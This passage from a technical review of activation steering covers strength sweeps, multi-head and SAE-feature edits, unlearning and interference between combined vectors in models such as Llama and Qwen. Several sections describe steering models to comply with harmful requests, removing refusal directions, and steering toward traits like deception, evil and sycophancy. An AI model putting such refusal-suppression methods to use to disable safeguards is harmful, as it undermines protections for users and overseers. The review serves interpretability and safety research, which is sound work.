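Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, medicine and math. They used eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters that they trained themselves, and the largest was Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

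The predictions held up well for single tokens. In each setting, the researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at a large α (usually 200) and traced their probabilities from α = 0 upward. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. This remained true when they steered only the last token position, scaled the vector to length 1, or built it from only ten texts on each side. The tokens fit the concept less often at early layers than at middle and late layers, where they usually did. Examples from those later layers include "murderous" and "terror" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math.

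The tokens with the highest M should dominate at large α, but this was generally true only at the final layer, not at intermediate layers. That makes sense because an edit at the final layer passes through no further attention or MLP blocks, so it comes closest to the simplified model.

Cross-entropy also behaved as predicted, forming a U around α = 0 in every model and flattening at large strengths in both directions. Steering toward evil lowered MMLU accuracy too, so the damage wasn't confined to predicting web text.

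A test on a larger model partly supports this. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares uniform steering on Qwen3.6-27B with two methods that shift activations in a more controlled way. Under uniform steering, cross-entropy rose further at high coefficients as coherence, rated by a judge model, fell. With the two controlled methods, cross-entropy fell as the coefficient for compassion increased, though it stayed well above that of an aligned baseline. So a stronger edit doesn't have to raise cross-entropy when the starting point is poor.

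The S-curve for the concept as a whole was the least reliable prediction. In their appendix, Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it "more often true than false". The curves were erratic at early layers, less consistent on Llama 2, and messier for harder concepts such as lying than for joy. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of steering strengths, and the output degenerated into text unrelated to the concept.

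In other cases, the judge misclassified texts. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured share of evil texts rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Instructing the judge to reject sadness and gibberish removed most of the early spike. The fix is plausible, but the researchers made it after seeing that the curve didn't fit, and they report it for only two concepts in one model.

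### A strength sweep toward the Eiffel Tower

In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the company had amplified an SAE feature for it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to do the same for the Eiffel Tower with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He added the direction of a single Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, where activations typically have a length of about 15, and raised the steering strength α from 0 to about 14. At each strength the model answered 50 prompts, and a judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the three AxBench scales.

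Below a steering strength of α = 5, the model behaved almost normally and didn't mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, mentions increased, while fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. The threshold was about 7 to 9, or roughly half the typical length of an activation. At higher strengths, mentions became rarer again, and the model produced strings such as "E E E E E".

This fall in the concept rating seems to contradict the S-curve, but it may have happened because one of the concept's own tokens took over, as B does in the three-token example. Llama's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so the repeated letter may be the first piece of the tower's name. If so, the judge no longer recognized the result as the Eiffel Tower. This is a guess, because Louapre didn't track token probabilities. The text broke down long before the limit where the prompt has no effect,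 since even at α = 14 the added vector was only about as long as the activation itself.

The best combined score came at α = 8.5, but it was low. On a larger set of 400 prompts, the steered answers averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.44 per answer, compared with 1.67 when Louapre told the model to mention the tower. The ratings are whole numbers, so an answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating.

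Some of those failures occur because the same steering strength affects some prompts more than others. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at α = 8 and produced gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11.

We would expect this from the theory. Suppose that a second prompt in the three-token example makes the target tokens ten times less likely, with starting probabilities of 0.99 for C, 0.008 for A and 0.002 for B. At α = 1.9, the concept has a probability of 61% after the first prompt but only 13% after the second. Raising α to 3.1 increases the concept's probability after the second prompt to 54%, but B alone then has a 79% probability after the first, so no single α suits both prompts.

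Some of the lost fluency was avoidable. Louapre later clamped the feature instead of adding its direction, which increased mentions of the tower without harming the other scores. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated tokens then made the text more fluent without reducing the mentions. About 20% of prompts still got a zero on at least one rating, apparently even with these changes.

Half the typical activation length is probably not a general rule for steering strength. Anthropic reported clamping features at 5 to 10 times their highest observed activation, which for this feature would mean values between about 25 and 50. Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and could not explain why much stronger steering worked on Claude.

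Features in the same model also respond at different steering strengths. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for the health effects of coffee and asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete "My favorite drink is". At a coefficient of 5 the model wrote coffee, at 6 it wrote hot tea followed by coffee, and at 8 its syntax began to break down. Some of their other coffee features had no effect until the coefficient reached 10 or more.

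A steering strength that is safe at one layer may be too much at another, even when it is measured relative to the length of the activations. *Look Before You Steer* scales each coefficient by that length, which in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and coherence collapsed there, although the edits at the two layers were apparently the same size relative to the activations.

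### Fifty behaviors on the same model

Bas and Novak, also working at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, found that the peak in trait expression varied in height and position with the kind of behavior. Personas such as pirates, along with style and formatting habits, reached the highest trait scores at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors such as deception peaked lower and declined sooner. Imitations of public figures did worst, and their quality dropped early.

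These rankings are hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, personality traits averaged a trait score of 90.8 under steering, well above the 67.1 for personas. They don't explain the difference. They also treated answers as missing when the judge refused to score them or gave no clear number, so the curves may leave out some of the worst text at high coefficients. The general rise and fall is better supported than the order of the categories.

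The best coefficient also depended on how many examples were used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and broke down later. Bas and Novak attribute this to lower noise. Part of a noisy vector points in directions unrelated to the trait, so raising α adds damage along with the intended effect. By contrast, the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behavior would respond to steering (correlation −0.05).

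The peaked curves in this study and the S-curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly measure different things. The original judge in the S-curve experiments accepted any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak asked whether an answer expressed a trait, which a few repeated words are less likely to do. The minority of behaviors that gained from stronger steering mostly involved formatting and style, and a habit of using dashes depends on particular tokens much more than neuroticism does. But the type of judge can't be the whole explanation, because the concept rating still fell when Louapre told the judge to ignore grammar and coherence.

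The target effect also peaks outside personas and landmarks. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) counts how many answers change when SAE features are steered. As strength increases, this count rises to roughly a single peak and then falls. In some settings, the paper avoids the strength that changes the most answers because that strength did worse in checks for side effects. The strength with the largest target effect can therefore already be too high.

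### One direction is the easy case

These results concern a single direction. In the simplified model, adding two vectors is the same as adding their sum, so each token still has at most one peak. But the sum may no longer favor one concept over all the others, in which case the target concept isn't guaranteed to keep rising. In a real transformer, the later layers also respond to the combined edit. The theory only bounds that response, so it can't predict whether several directions will reinforce or interfere with each other. Louapre steered up to eight Eiffel Tower features together, hoping for a much better result than steering one, but the improvement was marginal.

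## Editing more heads, directions or features

Many methods edit a set of components at once. Researchers usually score each component by how strongly it is linked to the target behavior, edit the k components with the highest scores, and find the best k by trying different values. As k grows, the result often improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. On some tasks, however, editing every attention head works about as well as editing a few.

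### Attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used an early version of this procedure to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. The model has 1,024 attention heads, and for each one they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell true answers from false ones by that head's output alone. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, but many were no better than chance. The researchers kept the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each by

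α σ θ

where θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false answers toward true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. A strength of 15 therefore means a shift of 15 standard deviations.

They tested the edited model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that Cheng and colleagues used later. Truthfulness times informativeness rose and then fell as the edit grew, and the researchers chose to edit 48 heads at a strength of 15. To find out whether they needed to select heads, they also edited every head at the same strength. For this comparison, they used the best strength for each type of edit.

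| Edit | Best strength | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| Selected heads, random directions | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 2.19 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 2.19 |
| Selected coordinates | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 4.01 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 2.41 |

Editing all heads helped, but less than editing the selected ones. It also raised cross-entropy by only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for the selected heads, probably because the best strength was only a quarter as high. Because Li and colleagues used a single strength for all heads, they couldn't edit the useful heads more strongly without doing the same to the rest.

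For the selected coordinates, they trained one probe on all heads together and edited the individual activation values with the largest probe weights. They edited as many values as the selected heads contain. Truthfulness rose the most, but cross-entropy nearly doubled and, judging from the scores, only about 71% of the answers were informative. So two edits that change the same number of values can have very different side effects.

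Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can also have a best number of heads. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B absurd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". Common sense suggests "moon", but the picture shows the sun. The researchers estimated which of the two words each head favored. They then formed one group from the heads that most consistently favored common sense and another from those that most consistently favored the picture, and multiplied their attention weights at the last token:

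common-sense heads: attention to the text × (1 + λ)

picture heads: attention to the image × (1 − λ)

At λ = 3, the edit multiplies the first group's attention to the text by 4 and the second group's attention to the image by −2, even though attention weights are never negative in normal operation.

Ortu and colleagues held λ at 3 and increased the number of heads in each group. The common-sense word beat the picture's word more often as they added heads, up to 20 per group, or 40 in all. In LLaVA-NeXT, it won in 74% of cases with 20 heads per group, up from 27% without the intervention. Adding more heads brought no further gain and, they warn, may make the model unstable.

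This measure compares only two words, so it misses some of the damage. At λ = 3, the common-sense word's average rank among all possible next tokens in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st, even though it ranked above the picture's word more often. The model's image captions stayed coherent at that strength but became repeated tokens at λ = 10.

When the researchers edited 100 random heads as a control, the balance between the two words hardly changed at any λ. The number of edited heads therefore can't explain the shift toward common sense. The control is less informative about side effects, because it measured only the balance between those two words. The edit also rescales existing attention. An average head in LLaVA-NeXT gives the image 22% of its attention, compared with about 60% for the picture heads, so the same λ probably changes random heads less.

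Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, ran a much larger sweep. They tried to make three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and SOLAR families, refuse harmless requests, criticize a haiku that the user loves, and answer in verse. To score a head for the verse task, they ran the model on a prompt that asked for prose, patched in that head's output from a prompt that asked for verse, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the verse response relative to the prose one. They then steered the top 1% to 10%, 50% or 100% of heads at strengths from 1 to 10.

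An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the target behavior, relevance and fluency. As the edits became broader or stronger, the success rate rose up to a point that depended on the task, then leveled off and dropped. Because success required top marks for fluency, a loss of fluency alone could cause the drop.

Across all settings, models and tasks, steering had an average success rate of 40% with heads chosen by patching and 27% with random heads. The choice of heads mattered more for some tasks than others. Steering a random 3% of heads achieved a 100% success rate in the haiku task, whereas answering in verse depended on a small set of heads.

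Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also added the steering vector to every head at strength 1. On some models and tasks, this worked about as well as steering selected heads at higher strengths. It barely lowered MMLU accuracy, but it sometimes harmed fluency and relevance. The methods that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower MMLU accuracy the most. Most of these results come from the same 50 prompts per task that the researchers used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new datasets, their best selections reduced flattery only 10% to 30% of the time and succeeded 20% to 80% of the time on the other two tasks.

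### Directions

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) edited 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions related to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To cause refusal, they added a weighted combination of the directions. To suppress it, they removed the part of the activation along any of the directions at every layer in the middle third of the model. A response counted toward their combined score only if it showed the intended change and was coherent.

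In Qwen, removing three or five directions made responses less coherent and lowered the combined score. This happened both with directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts and with directions that separate refusals from helpful answers to the same harmless question. Adding directions of the first kind did not cause these declines. One direction already had nearly the full effect, and adding more changed little.

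When adding directions, Wang and colleagues chose the layer and coefficients that worked best on a validation set for each number of directions. Removal has no coefficient, so they couldn't adjust its strength. With two of their three methods for finding directions, each larger set also spans everything the smaller one did, so removing it takes away at least as much of the activation. They suggest that the extra directions overlap with ones the model needs for general abilities.

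### Sparse-autoencoder features

The Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also used an optimization procedure to choose a separate strength for each feature it edited. A search found 19 features for the tower across seven layers. The experiment combined two of them, and then eight from four middle layers. Combining features was only marginally better than using one, because the answers became more fluent and followed instructions better but mentioned the tower slightly less often.

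When each feature has its own strength, adding features can't lower the best possible score, because the optimizer can set the new strengths to zero. But the optimizer can still miss the best setting, especially when it tunes eight strengths using noisy ratings. The small gain suggests that the features were largely redundant, although an imperfect search could also explain it.

Researchers also suppress SAE features to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using two small Gemma models and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They selected features that fire often on text about bioweapons and rarely on ordinary text, then clamped each one to a negative value whenever it fired.

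Clamping features to zero had no noticeable effect. On one question examined closely, the model kept giving the right answer with near certainty until a single feature was clamped to about −10. By about −20, it was just as certain of a wrong answer. Side effects were still very small at that point, and accuracy on unrelated questions didn't drop until the clamp value went below −30.

Farrell and colleagues then compared clamping 10, 20 and 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, using values from −1 to −100. Clamping 10 features raised cross-entropy on web text the least. None of the three numbers had a clear advantage in accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions.

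In this method, k is only an upper limit on how many features change at a given token, because features that don't fire stay as they are. But a longer list affects more tokens. Farrell and colleagues discard features that fire too often on ordinary text, for example on more than 1% of tokens. With that cutoff, 10 features can affect at most 10% of ordinary tokens, while 50 could affect up to half. Longer lists could therefore raise cross-entropy even if the fiftieth feature is no more harmful than the first.

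Later versions made the clamping more selective. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, point to two from 2025, by Khoriaty and colleagues and by Muhamed and colleagues, which use conditional clamping as a dynamic guardrail. Hatua and colleagues themselves suppress many more features, between 50 and 500, to make three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B forget fictional authors. They score each feature by how much more active it is on text about the author to be forgotten than on text about the others. They then multiply the activation of each selected feature by

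w = e^(−4s)

where s is the feature's score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest-ranked selected feature to 1 for the highest. The top feature keeps about 2% of its activation, and the last one keeps all of it.

This limits the harm from weak features at the end of the list, but it also makes the edit stronger as the list grows. Suppose three features have scores of 10, 8 and 6. The second has s = 0.5 and keeps 14% of its activation, while the third is unchanged. Adding a fourth feature with a score of 2 reduces the second to 5% of its activation and the third to 14%.

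Hatua and colleagues report results by layer and by the total number of features in the SAE, so they don't identify the best number of features to suppress. In the larger models, an SAE with more features made forgetting more selective. With Llama, the damage to text about the forgotten author was about 3.1 times the damage to text about other authors when the SAE had 4,000 features, and 6.1 times when it had 64,000. But larger SAEs also led to more damage to the text that the model was supposed to retain. Perplexity on that text rose by 23.8 with the largest SAE and by 3.0 with the smallest.

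### Badly ranked components

Performance can peak at an intermediate number of edits, k, even if the edits don't interact. Researchers add the best-ranked components first, so later ones help less, and some may make the behavior worse. Suppose the separate effects of six heads are +5, +3, +2, +1, 0 and −1, and they add up. The total rises from 5 to 8, 10 and 11, stays at 11, and then falls to 10. If each edit also reduces fluency by an amount worth 1.5 on the same scale, the best number of heads drops from four to three.

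This explanation is plausible because the usual scores don't measure how including a component in the final edit will affect the model's output. Li and colleagues' probes detect whether a head carries information about truth, but the model may not use that information when it generates text. Some directions that reliably detect a concept even suppress it when researchers add them, so a head can score highly and still push the output the wrong way.

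Patching measures a head's actual effect on the output, but only while every other head stays as it was. The effect may differ once the researchers have edited dozens of others. Patching each head separately is also expensive, so many researchers estimate its effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = gradient × change in the head's output

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every head with two forward passes and one backward pass. But it uses only the slope at the starting point, so the estimate is reliable only for small changes, not for steering at ten times the normal difference between two prompts.

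The approximation did little harm in experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Steering heads chosen by gradient succeeded 40% of the time on average, the same as steering heads chosen by full patching. The choice of score mattered more, since ranking heads by the effect of setting each one's output to zero gave a success rate of 26%, no better than choosing them at random. The heads required to distinguish two responses are apparently not always the best ones to steer.

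The ranking of heads also changes with the data. When Ortu and colleagues repeated their procedure on more realistic pictures of objects in the wrong color, 10 to 14 of the 20 heads in each group were the same as before. That overlap is far too large to be chance, but the other 6 to 10 heads in each group ranked in the top 20 on only one dataset. If most of those heads are near the cutoff, selecting more than 20 would add heads whose ranks depend even more on the choice of pictures.

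Adding components with weak effects would make behavior level off. It would get worse only if some of those components push it the wrong way or have side effects that outweigh their benefits. One direct test would be to edit only the heads ranked 21st to 40th. Another would be to add the same heads in many random orders and average the results. If the heads' effects add up, the average curve should be a straight line with no peak.

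### Total size

Each added edit can also move the activations further. Li and colleagues point out that editing any number of heads in one layer amounts to adding a single constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector gets too long, it should cause the same problems as a steering vector with a high α.

As in the Qwen example, the total length depends on the cosines between the edits. For n edits at the same layer, each of length a and with a cosine of c between any two, it is

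a √(n + n(n − 1)c)

Suppose each edit has length 4 and text breaks down once the total exceeds 7.5, half the typical activation length in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

| Number of edits | Total length, c = 0 | Total length, c = 0.2 | Length per edit to stay at 7.5, c = 0 | Length per edit to stay at 7.5, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
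| 4 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The fourth edit passes the limit if the directions are at right angles, but the third already does if they are slightly aligned, with c = 0.2. The difference between the two cases widens as n grows.

The best number of edits also depends on how strong each one is. If the edits have length 2 and are at right angles, it takes 15 of them, instead of four, to pass the limit. So the peak that Ortu and colleagues found at 20 heads per group may apply only at λ = 3.

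Several controls show that size can't be the whole explanation, because equally strong edits can have very different effects. In Li and colleagues' comparison, random directions at the selected heads raised cross-entropy by only 0.03 at a strength of 20, while the truthful directions raised it by 0.25 at the same strength. (The random edits may have been somewhat smaller, since the method scales each one by how much the head's activations normally vary along it.)

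Farrell and colleagues ran a similar control for SAE features. They kept the rule for when to edit but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less of the biology knowledge than using the original directions did, and it raised cross-entropy more. In the older gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked as well as the original ones. A large push in any direction may therefore have been enough to disrupt the answers in the older model, but not in the newer one.

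### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies separated breadth from size by weakening each edit as the number of edits grew, the approach shown in the last two columns of the table. Ortu and colleagues kept λ fixed, so the total edit probably grew with every head. Farrell and colleagues used the same clamp values for 10, 20 and 50 features, so tokens on which more of the selected features fired got a larger push. When Wang and colleagues removed directions, two of their methods could only increase the total edit. When they added directions, and in the Eiffel Tower experiment, the strengths could vary, but the aim was to get the best score, not to keep the total size constant. The closest to a matched comparison is still Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's, with three features at −500 and one at −1000.

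Li and colleagues didn't match sizes either, but we can roughly estimate them. If all the shifts were equally long and at right angles to each other, the total size would be 20 × √48 ≈ 139 for 48 heads at a strength of 20, and 5 × √1024 = 160 for 1,024 heads at a strength of 5. The best strength fell to a quarter when the number of heads rose about 21-fold, which is close to what we would expect if total size were the limit. But even with similar total sizes, editing the 48 selected heads increased truthfulness more and also raised cross-entropy more. The estimate ignores differences between heads and layers, but if it is roughly right, the choice of heads made a difference that size can't explain, which favors the ranking explanation.

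The same reasoning may explain why steering every head did so little damage in the experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. If the edit to all heads at strength 1 has size 1, then under the same assumptions, steering a share p of the heads at strength α has size α√p. The researchers' best selection for making Qwen refuse covered 9% of heads at strength 7, which gives a size of 7 × √0.09 = 2.1, so it was probably a larger edit than steering every head. Their grid also includes settings of about equal size, such as 1% of heads at strength 10, 4% at strength 5 and all heads at strength 1. Comparing success rates across those settings would come close to isolating the effect of steering more heads.

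If every component is useful, editing more of them should work better at a fixed total size. Suppose each edit points partly in a shared, useful direction, with a cosine of 0.45, and the rest of each edit is unrelated to the others. Any two edits then have a cosine of about 0.2. One edit of length 7.5 moves the activation by about 3.4 in the useful direction. Four edits, scaled down so that their sum also has length 7.5, move it by about 5.3, because the useful parts add up while the unrelated parts partly cancel. The advantage disappears if the extra edits contain nothing useful.

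Results for wider edits are consistent with this. Steering every head at strength 1 still worked on some tasks, and combining eight Eiffel Tower features did no harm when each had its own strength. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, truthfulness kept rising with the number of heads edited, although the combined score did not. But each of these edits had a single goal, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suspect that steering every head will fail when researchers want to control several concepts at once.

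## Interference between edits

Researchers who steer toward several concepts at once often find that the edit for one concept changes another. An edit with a single goal can also change features it wasn't meant to. Because of this interference, a broad edit could do harm even if each component is useful and the edit's total length is no greater than that of a single strong edit.

### What counts as interference

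A later component can detect a feature by how far the activation h extends along some direction u of length 1. Call this number, u·h, the feature's reading. If researchers add n edits, each of size aᵢ along a direction dᵢ of length 1, the reading changes by

a₁ cos(d₁, u) + a₂ cos(d₂, u) + ... + aₙ cos(dₙ, u)

If the researchers meant to edit u, one of these terms is the intended change and the rest are interference. In the Qwen example, pushing away from three directions at once with a coefficient of −500 changed their readings by about −545, −610 and −675, which is 9% to 35% further than intended. The readings moved too far because two of the three cosines between the directions were positive.

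The length of an edit doesn't determine how much it interferes. An edit of length 10 shifts another feature's reading by 5 if the cosine between them is 0.5, and by nothing if they are at right angles. Interference also differs from self-repair, where later components make up for part of what an ablation removed. Self-repair depends on how the rest of the network responds, whereas interference follows from the directions alone and is already in the residual stream when the next component reads it. (Edits at right angles can still affect each other's results, because the later layers aren't linear.)

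### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, directions overlap because a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple case. Three independent concepts can't all be at right angles in a plane, so an edit to one affects others. The largest overlap is smallest when the concepts lie along three lines 60 degrees apart. An edit of size a to one concept then moves the reading for each of the other two by a/2, up or down.

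With thousands of dimensions, there is much more room. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, draw on a classical result called the Welch bound. It implies that for N directions in m dimensions, where N is larger than m, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least

(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

For three directions in a plane, the lower bound on the mean squared cosine between pairs is 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. Miller and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. For that SAE, the bound is about 0.0004, or a typical cosine of 0.02, and random directions would overlap only slightly more.

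When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be orthogonal, but a typical pair needs to overlap only slightly. Large overlaps tend to occur between related concepts. For example, *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found a cosine of 0.76 between steering vectors for deception and dishonesty.

### How small overlaps add up

Even slight overlaps can matter when there are many edits. Suppose n edits, each of size a, all have a cosine of c with a feature that nobody meant to edit. The feature's reading then shifts by nca. With c = 0.05 and n = 20, the shift is a, the same as from one edit made directly to the feature. But if each cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total is ca√n, or about 0.22a.

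| Number of edits (c = 0.05) | Shift if all overlaps have the same sign | Typical shift with random signs | Total length, edits at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05a | 0.05a | 1.0a |
| 5 | 0.25a | 0.11a | 2.2a |
| 20 | 1.00a | 0.22a | 4.5a |
| 80 | 4.00a | 0.45a | 8.9a |

Interference therefore makes editing more components harmful mainly when the overlaps line up, even if researchers shrink each edit to hold the total length constant. At a fixed total length, going from one edit to 20 makes the shift about 4.5 times as large if the overlaps are aligned, but doesn't change it if they are random. Comparing interventions at matched total length could therefore separate the effect of interference from that of size.

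Overlaps are more likely to point in the same direction when researchers choose all the features for the same reason. For example, twenty features for hazardous biology might each overlap slightly with ordinary biology. Checking the features in pairs wouldn't reveal the combined overlap, because no single cosine similarity would be large.

The same can happen between two groups of features. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that two groups with no feature in common can span overlapping subspaces, and it measures the worst case by the angles between those subspaces. In an extreme example, two groups have 20 features each, with right angles within each group and a cosine of 0.05 between any two features from different groups. The sum of the first group then points in exactly the same direction as the sum of the second, so adding all of the first group in equal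 amounts also adds all of the second.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified linear model. Editing one feature by an amount a contributes a term to their upper bound on the output error that is proportional to a² times the sum of the squared cosines between that feature and all the others. Their theorem covers one edit at a time. Extending the same algebra to several edits means summing the shifts in each reading before squaring them, so 20 aligned overlaps contribute about 20 times as much as 20 overlaps with random signs.

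### Adding up steering vectors

The most direct way to steer a model toward several traits is to add together a vector for each. Ghasemi and colleagues describe two reasons this often fails. One is that the vectors differ in length. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest trait vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate the sum unless the vectors were rescaled.

The other reason is that edits interfere with each other. At layer 14 of the same model, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46. If we add both vectors in a pair, each with length 1, the activation's projection onto each vector changes by 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second, instead of by 1. The right coefficient for each vector therefore depends on which others are present, and good coefficients get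 harder to find with every added attribute.

ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' method, rotates activations instead. It builds a subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen attributes. At each new token, it checks which attributes have a negative reading and combines their directions into one target, giving more weight to those with the most negative readings. It then rotates the activation's component in the subspace toward that target without changing its length, and leaves the rest unchanged. An optional boost adds a further push after the rotation. ORBIT does this twice in every layer, while plain addition acts at one layer.

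Ghasemi and colleagues compared the two methods on five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and five traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy). They tried every combination of one, two or three attributes within each group. For plain addition, they used the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. A judge scored each attribute from 0 to 10, and the table shows the average gain over the unsteered model.

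| Attributes and model | Addition, one attribute | Addition, three | ORBIT, one attribute | ORBIT, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.95 | 0.27 | 2.31 | 0.57 |
| Tones, Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.78 | 0.41 | 2.93 | 0.38 |
| Tones, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.58 | 2.28 | 0.49 |
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.26 | 0.41 | 2.56 | 1.83 |
| Traits, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.60 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 1.39 |
| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.51 | 1.97 |

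When the number of traits rose from one to three, plain addition kept 22% of its gain, averaged over the three models, while ORBIT kept 83%. For tones, both methods kept 19%.

ORBIT was most useful for the traits, where there was probably less overlap to deal with, which is odd if overlap is the main problem. Most of the trait vectors had only small cosines with each other, while some of the tones overlapped a good deal. Ghasemi and colleagues think ORBIT succeeds with resistant traits such as deception because a rotation preserves the activation's length, so they can apply it at every layer. Adding vectors at every layer would make the text incoherent.

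The boost also accounts for much of the gain. Across pairs of traits on Qwen, rotation alone scored 2.43, and the boost raised this to 3.51. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100, so ORBIT also has a limit on strength.

The percentages are rough because the judge also scored unedited text higher when it rated several attributes. In Llama-3.2-3B, unedited text scored 3.80 for tone with one tone and 5.22 with three, even though every tone appears equally often in both sets. That left every method less room for improvement with three tones.

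A smaller experiment gives better evidence that treating the attributes jointly helps. Ghasemi and colleagues rotated Llama-3.2-3B toward empathy and sycophancy separately, then combined the two rotations by adding them, averaging them or applying one after the other. None of these variants raised sycophancy above 2.00, compared with 1.94 in the unsteered model. ORBIT raised sycophancy to 3.44 and empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. But with the conflicting pair, concise and expert, ORBIT raised the average score only from 6.63 to 7.03, while averaging the two rotations reached 6.91.

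### When plain addition works

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) got much better results from plain addition. They steered two Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B) to answer in another language, comply with harmful requests or be brief. They chose the layer and strength for each attribute by first testing it alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

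The combinations were compared with written instructions in the prompt, using the harmonic mean of the scores for each target attribute and for relevance. Steering for language and compliance together beat prompting on average in all four models. So did steering for all three attributes, although the results varied more between languages. Steering for language and brevity together generally did worse than prompting.

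Prompting is a weak baseline in the tests with harmful requests because the models often refuse regardless of the instructions. Still, these results show that vectors can be added without destroying their effects.

Kang and colleagues suggest that adding the vectors for the three attributes worked because they were nearly at right angles to each other. That seems a better explanation than the use of separate layers. A vector added at layer 6 is still in the residual stream at layer 14, so separating the layers doesn't remove any overlap between their directions. Two of the vectors also shared a layer in the three-way test.

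The weaker results also fit this explanation. The vectors for language and brevity overlapped slightly in later layers, and that pair did worst. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the compliance vector to language steering worsened the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosine similarity with the compliance vector. Kang and colleagues treat this as preliminary, and a pattern in two languages in one model could easily be a coincidence.

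In another set of experiments, adding vectors at separate layers was not enough to prevent interference. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward writing styles such as sarcasm, rhyme and short, punchy sentences. They combined up to four vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails, and compared four methods: adding orthogonalized vectors, adding each vector at a different layer, and two ways of averaging them.

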